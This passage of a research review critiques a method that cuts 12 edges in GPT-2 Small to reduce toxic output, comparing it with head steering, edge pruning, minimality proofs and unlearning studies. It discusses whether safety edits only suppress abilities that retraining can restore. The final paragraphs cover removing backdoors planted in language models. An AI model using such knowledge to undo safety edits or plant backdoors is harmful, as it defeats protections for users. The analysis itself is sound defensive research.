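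The network may also still be able to recognise a 3, even with an accuracy of 21%. It could get that score by guessing at random or by giving most 3s the same wrong output, and in the second case it would still be treating them as a group.

### A later test on larger models

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several of the checks missing from *Circuit Breaking*. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of toxic prompts, included random controls and collected human ratings. They also used Detoxify, but they worked with whole attention heads instead of edges.

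They rank the heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency,

$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y,\; Y(Z = z) = y\big).$$

If $y$ means "toxic" and $z$ is a signal from a head, this is the probability that the text would be toxic with the signal and harmless without it. Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so they estimate a lower bound on this probability from recorded activations. They use a linear model to predict toxicity from the head's output, adjusting for factors such as topic and style that affect many heads at once. They present the result as a principled way to select heads and do not claim to have fully identified the causes of toxicity. Li and colleagues' mask is more direct in one respect, because training it involves partly cutting each edge and measuring the effect on the loss.

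After choosing the heads, Wang, Chen and colleagues mostly steered them, adding a fixed vector to each head's output. The vector points from the head's average output on toxic sentences to its average output on harmless paraphrases. Steering reduced average toxicity by 10% to 49% across the twelve combinations of model and prompt set. It always did better than steering heads chosen by how well a simple classifier could detect toxicity from their outputs, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between the two halves of the data. Steering had almost no effect on a larger model, Vicuna-13B, where toxicity started at 0.2127 and ended between 0.2038 and 0.2151, depending on the settings.

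In a version of the method that adapts the vector to each prompt, steering 36 selected heads in LLaMA-3-8B reduced toxicity by 30.9%, compared with 2.1% for 36 random heads, which supports the method's choice of heads. Human ratings also showed a reduction, but they are weak evidence. Two of the paper's authors rated completions of 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced each text. The average rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of about three completions.

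One of their experiments is close to *Circuit Breaking*. They ablated the top-ranked heads in LLaMA-3-8B without any steering:

| Heads ablated | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2499 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 0.2327 | 12.94 |
| 12 | 0.2250 | 14.01 |
| 24 | 0.2179 | 15.40 |
| 36 | 0.2088 | 16.09 |

Ablating 36 heads reduced toxicity by 16% and raised perplexity by 24%. Steering the same number of heads with a fixed vector reduced toxicity by 27% and left perplexity at 13.02. In GPT-2 Small, cutting 12 edges reduced toxicity by 28% and raised perplexity on web text by less than 2%. These figures fit Li and colleagues' argument for cutting edges, but they don't show that it is better than ablating heads, because the models, prompts and perplexity measures all differ.

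Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested the steered models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. At the settings they used for their main results, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points. In LLaMA-3-8B, for example, it fell from 51.4% to 46.7%, although perplexity hardly changed. A model can therefore lose some of its ability to reason while the average quality of its predictions stays almost the same. Li and colleagues measured specificity in GPT-2 only by this average quality.

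## Whether the cut removes the behaviour or suppresses it

GPT-2 Small wrote milder text with 12 edges cut. The model may have lost the ability to produce abuse, or only one way of using that ability. If the ability remains, the abuse could return when someone retrains the model or words a prompt differently.

### Circuits and cuts

Li and Janson define circuit discovery as the search for a small part of a model that is sufficient for a task when everything else is ablated. In "Circuit Breaking", Li and colleagues describe their method as a search for necessary edges. They picture a circuit as running vertically from input to output, and their method as finding a horizontal cut across it.

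The word "necessary" needs care. Suppose a model has two parallel routes from input to output. One runs through component $A$, along edges $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the other through component $B$, along edges $b_1$ and $b_2$. The model writes abusive text if a signal arrives by either route.

Each route is then a sufficient circuit. No single edge is necessary, because cutting any one of them leaves the other route open. Stopping the abuse takes at least one edge from each route, so there are four smallest cuts: $\{a_1,b_1\}$, $\{a_1,b_2\}$, $\{a_2,b_1\}$ and $\{a_2,b_2\}$. No edge belongs to all four. In general, a set of edges $S$ is a cut if

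$$S \cap C \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every sufficient circuit } C.$$

So a successful cut doesn't show that the behaviour depends on each edge in the cut, or that the cut is as small as it could be. Cutting $\{a_1,a_2,b_1\}$ also stops the abuse, although two edges would have been enough.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They distinguish it from an AND gate, where the receiving component needs all its incoming signals, and an adder, where each signal contributes part of the effect. The smallest circuit sufficient for the behaviour includes every edge into an AND gate but only one edge into an OR gate. The smallest set of edges whose removal breaks the behaviour includes every edge into an OR gate but only one into an AND gate. Both include every edge into an adder. In their experiments, OR gates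 typically linked backup routes for the same function.

Removing the 12 edges lowered average toxicity by only 28%. The model could still write abuse without them, so this wasn't a cut in the strict sense. The model may have had other routes to abuse, or the 12 edges may have carried only some of several signals whose effects add up. The measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

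Backup routes are also hard for the training procedure to find. If two routes are perfectly redundant, slightly weakening either one changes nothing, so gradient descent doesn't start cutting them. Chen and colleagues argue that methods which estimate each edge's effect from a gradient miss OR gates completely for this reason. Li and colleagues' mask starts from the intact model, so it could get stuck in the same way. However, real routes are rarely perfectly redundant, and the early phase of training, which seems to encourage ablation, may help.

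*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method to find a small set of edges that can perform a task, rather than to remove a behaviour. It trains a mask to match the full model's predictions with as few edges as possible, so the mask cuts nearly all of them, whereas Li and colleagues penalise each cut. In CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small, about 1,550 of the 3.88 million edges (0.04%) were enough to match the full model's performance on a logic task.

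Learning a mask over edges is therefore feasible in much larger models than the one Li and colleagues used. But cutting the edges of a circuit found this way might not remove the behaviour. In the example with two routes, Edge Pruning would keep one route and discard the other. If the kept route were then cut, the model would still produce abuse through the discarded one.

### How small a cut can be

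Li and colleagues' penalty favours small sets of edges but doesn't guarantee the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. Their example is a toy model with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

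The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Combining all six components with $\oplus$ gives $x_2$, so a circuit works if it also gives $x_2$.

| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
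| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

Testing components one at a time isn't enough. In the circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which works alone.

The same distinctions apply to cuts, but the test is to restore edges instead of removing components. To show that their cut was locally minimal, Li and colleagues would have had to restore each of the 12 edges in turn and check that toxicity rose each time. Showing subset-minimality would have meant testing about 4,000 combinations, which is still practical for a model this small. They report neither check. Proving that no set of 11 edges would work as well is much harder, because there are about $10^{37}$ such sets to rule out.

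Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components never breaks a working circuit, the smallest cut is the smallest set that shares a component with every working circuit. Finding that set is the minimum hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though modern solvers often work in practice. Hadad and colleagues used such a solver on small image classifiers and limited the search to blocking sets of at most three components.

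Their condition may not hold in a language model. It fails even in the toy example, where $v_1$ works alone but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together do not. Similarly, ablating one more edge in GPT-2 could bring some abuse back if that edge carried a signal suppressing the abuse.

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they look for the neurons that an animal needs for a behaviour. In fruit flies, suppressing one pair of neurons eliminates certain feeding behaviours. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, study "vital sets", which overlap with every sufficient set of neurons and so correspond to cuts. They prove that even finding the neurons that are vital on their own is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with input size.

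That proof depends on feedback loops, which make it hard even to predict whether the output neuron will ever fire. GPT-2's graph has no loops, so a researcher can find every edge that is necessary on its own by ablating each of the 11,611 edges in turn and running the model each time, but testing combinations of edges is difficult.

These hardness results concern the worst case, but they explain why a learned mask is unlikely to come with a proof that it is the smallest possible. A cut can still be useful without that proof, because it only has to be small enough to spare other behaviours.

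### Small cuts in later studies

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026) provides the best later support for small cuts. It uses unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. Reproducing 85% of the difference in a model's preferences between the two kinds of sentence required keeping 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

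Destroying the preference took far fewer edges. Ablating the 20 top-ranked edges left less than a tenth of it in each of the four models, while ablating other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. Searching the rest of the graph after removing the circuit turned up no strong backup.

This fits Li and colleagues' expectation that a behaviour can depend on a few edges, but these edges may not specialise in telling people from things. One of the highest-ranked edges connects the input to the first MLP block, which probably helps to process every word. The researchers ablated edges by substituting the signal from the paired sentence, so cutting this edge in effect gives the block "blinded" instead of "examined". That could change the model's preference even if no part of the model specialised in the distinction. Replacing the same signal with zero might make the model worse at handling all kinds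 of text.

The circuits also didn't always carry over to related tasks. When the researchers used different sentences and asked for names instead of common nouns, the full GPT-2 Small was 86% accurate, but the circuit alone was only 5% accurate. The model evidently used other edges for this closely related task. Similarly, a cut learned from one message board could miss other kinds of abuse.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, had less success stopping a behaviour by switching off parts of a model. The models studied wrote insecure code after training on examples of it, even when the examples were labelled "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal signals into thousands of simpler components called features, and picked four that were especially active when the model wrote insecure code. With those features set to zero while the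 model ran, 88% of its outputs were still insecure. Fine-tuning the model with the features set to zero reduced the rate to 0%.

Enkhbayar concludes that redundant circuits made up for the missing features at run time. A simpler explanation is that the features had little influence in the first place. Making them two or five times stronger had no significant effect either, and Enkhbayar selected them because they were active, not because they changed the output. Li and colleagues, by contrast, chose edges by their effect on the loss. Enkhbayar also gives no result for the same fine-tuning with the features left on, so the fine-tuning itself may explain the fall to 0%. I don't think these results are strong evidence against ablation at run time.

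Cutting too much can make a model write nonsense, as Llama-2-7B did when Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, 2025) ablated an entire circuit during full-length generation.

### What remains inside the model

In one sense the cut removes nothing, because restoring the 12 edges brings back the original model. Whether the abuse would return with the edges still cut is a more interesting question.

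In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) studied a similar question for facts. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong answers about which sport certain athletes play, and varied which components they changed. Some edits changed the components with the largest measured effect on the output, and others changed the MLP blocks that look up the athlete's sport. To find those blocks, they trained simple classifiers on the signals after each layer and noted where the classifiers became much better at identifying the sport.

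Next, they retrained the edited models on the correct answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at components with a large effect on the output recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup stage.

After some of the output-based edits, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy, so the models were apparently still looking up the answer even though they had stopped giving it. Changing the question format could make them give it again. In a related experiment on basketball players, one output-based edit reduced accuracy to zero on the usual prompt, but the models still picked the right sport in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 11.0% after the lookup edit.

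Guo and colleagues edited weights rather than cutting edges, so applying their result to *Circuit Breaking* is an inference. But Li and colleagues also chose their edges by the effect on the output, so their cut may block the path from the model's internal representation of abuse to the words it writes and leave the representation intact.

There are also reasons for caution. In the retraining test, fine-tuning the whole model did about as well as editing the lookup stage. On a second, more varied set of facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% whichever components Guo and colleagues had edited. Abuse may also have no lookup stage, since it is a way of writing rather than a single fact.

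Guo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Andrew Lee and colleagues, which found that a model trained to be non-toxic still contained its representations of toxicity but no longer used them. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that couldn't represent abuse would be bad at recognising it.

Work on relearning suggests that an edit with fewer side effects may also last longer. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn hazardous facts about biology and cybersecurity, then tried to bring them back by training it on other facts from the same field. Across 50 runs, retraining could generally reverse only the unlearning that happened after the model's loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%.

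Sondej and Yang think that crude unlearning damages general knowledge that harmless text also depends on, and that retraining on related text repairs this knowledge and makes the hazardous facts accessible again. By this standard, the 12-edge cut looks vulnerable to retraining, since it raised the loss on web text by about 0.4%, while the 84-edge cut lowered it. But Sondej and Yang found their threshold by trial and error, in a different model and with edits to weights, so it may not apply to edge cuts.

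They also cite a 2024 study by Michelle Lo and colleagues that is more similar to *Circuit Breaking* because it used ablation. After losing the neurons for a concept, models quickly relearned it by repurposing neurons with similar meanings. GPT-2 Small still has 11,599 edges after the 12-edge cut, so it could probably relearn to produce abuse too. The amount of retraining this would take is what matters, but Li and colleagues did not measure it.

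### What Li and colleagues tested and what they claimed

To show that an edit removes a behaviour rather than suppressing it, researchers would need to check that the behaviour does not return on unfamiliar prompts, under deliberate attempts to elicit it, after a little fine-tuning, or when the prompt contains examples of it. A classifier trained on the model's activations should not be able to recover the unwanted knowledge. The edit should also leave other abilities intact and work better than simple alternatives, such as instructing the model to behave well.

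Li and colleagues tested the edited model on typical prompts, checked for side effects, and compared their cuts with other ways of editing the model. They did not fine-tune the edited model, test whether examples in the prompt could bring the behaviour back, or look for hidden knowledge. Their toxic prompts resemble the test with examples, since each one is itself abusive, but they didn't vary how much abuse the model read before writing.

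These tests would take little compute on GPT-2 Small. For instance, one could keep the 12 edges cut, fine-tune the model on a few dozen toxic posts, and record how quickly its completions became as toxic as before. If the toxicity returned quickly, that would suggest the cut had suppressed the behaviour rather than removed it.

Li and colleagues called their toxicity results preliminary. They claimed that the cut "mitigates" toxic generation and acknowledged that it "does not eradicate the model's toxicity". However, their title and conclusion refer to removing behaviours, which is a stronger claim than the GPT-2 experiment supports.

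Suppression may be enough when a company runs the model on its own servers and nobody else can retrain it, since a reliable reduction in abusive text is useful even if the model keeps the underlying ability. But if the weights are public, the cut offers little protection against someone who wants to retrain the model to be abusive again.

Li and colleagues proposed disabling backdoors as a promising next use. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model during training, that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Wu and Wang had already removed backdoors in 2021 by learning which neurons to set to zero, and Guan and colleagues had done so in 2022 with very little data.

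The method may work better on backdoors than on toxicity. A trigger separates bad inputs from good ones much more clearly than a change in tone does, so an edit should be less likely to damage the model's performance on ordinary text. But training the mask requires examples of the bad behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have none. Wu and Wang looked for neurons sensitive to small adversarial changes.
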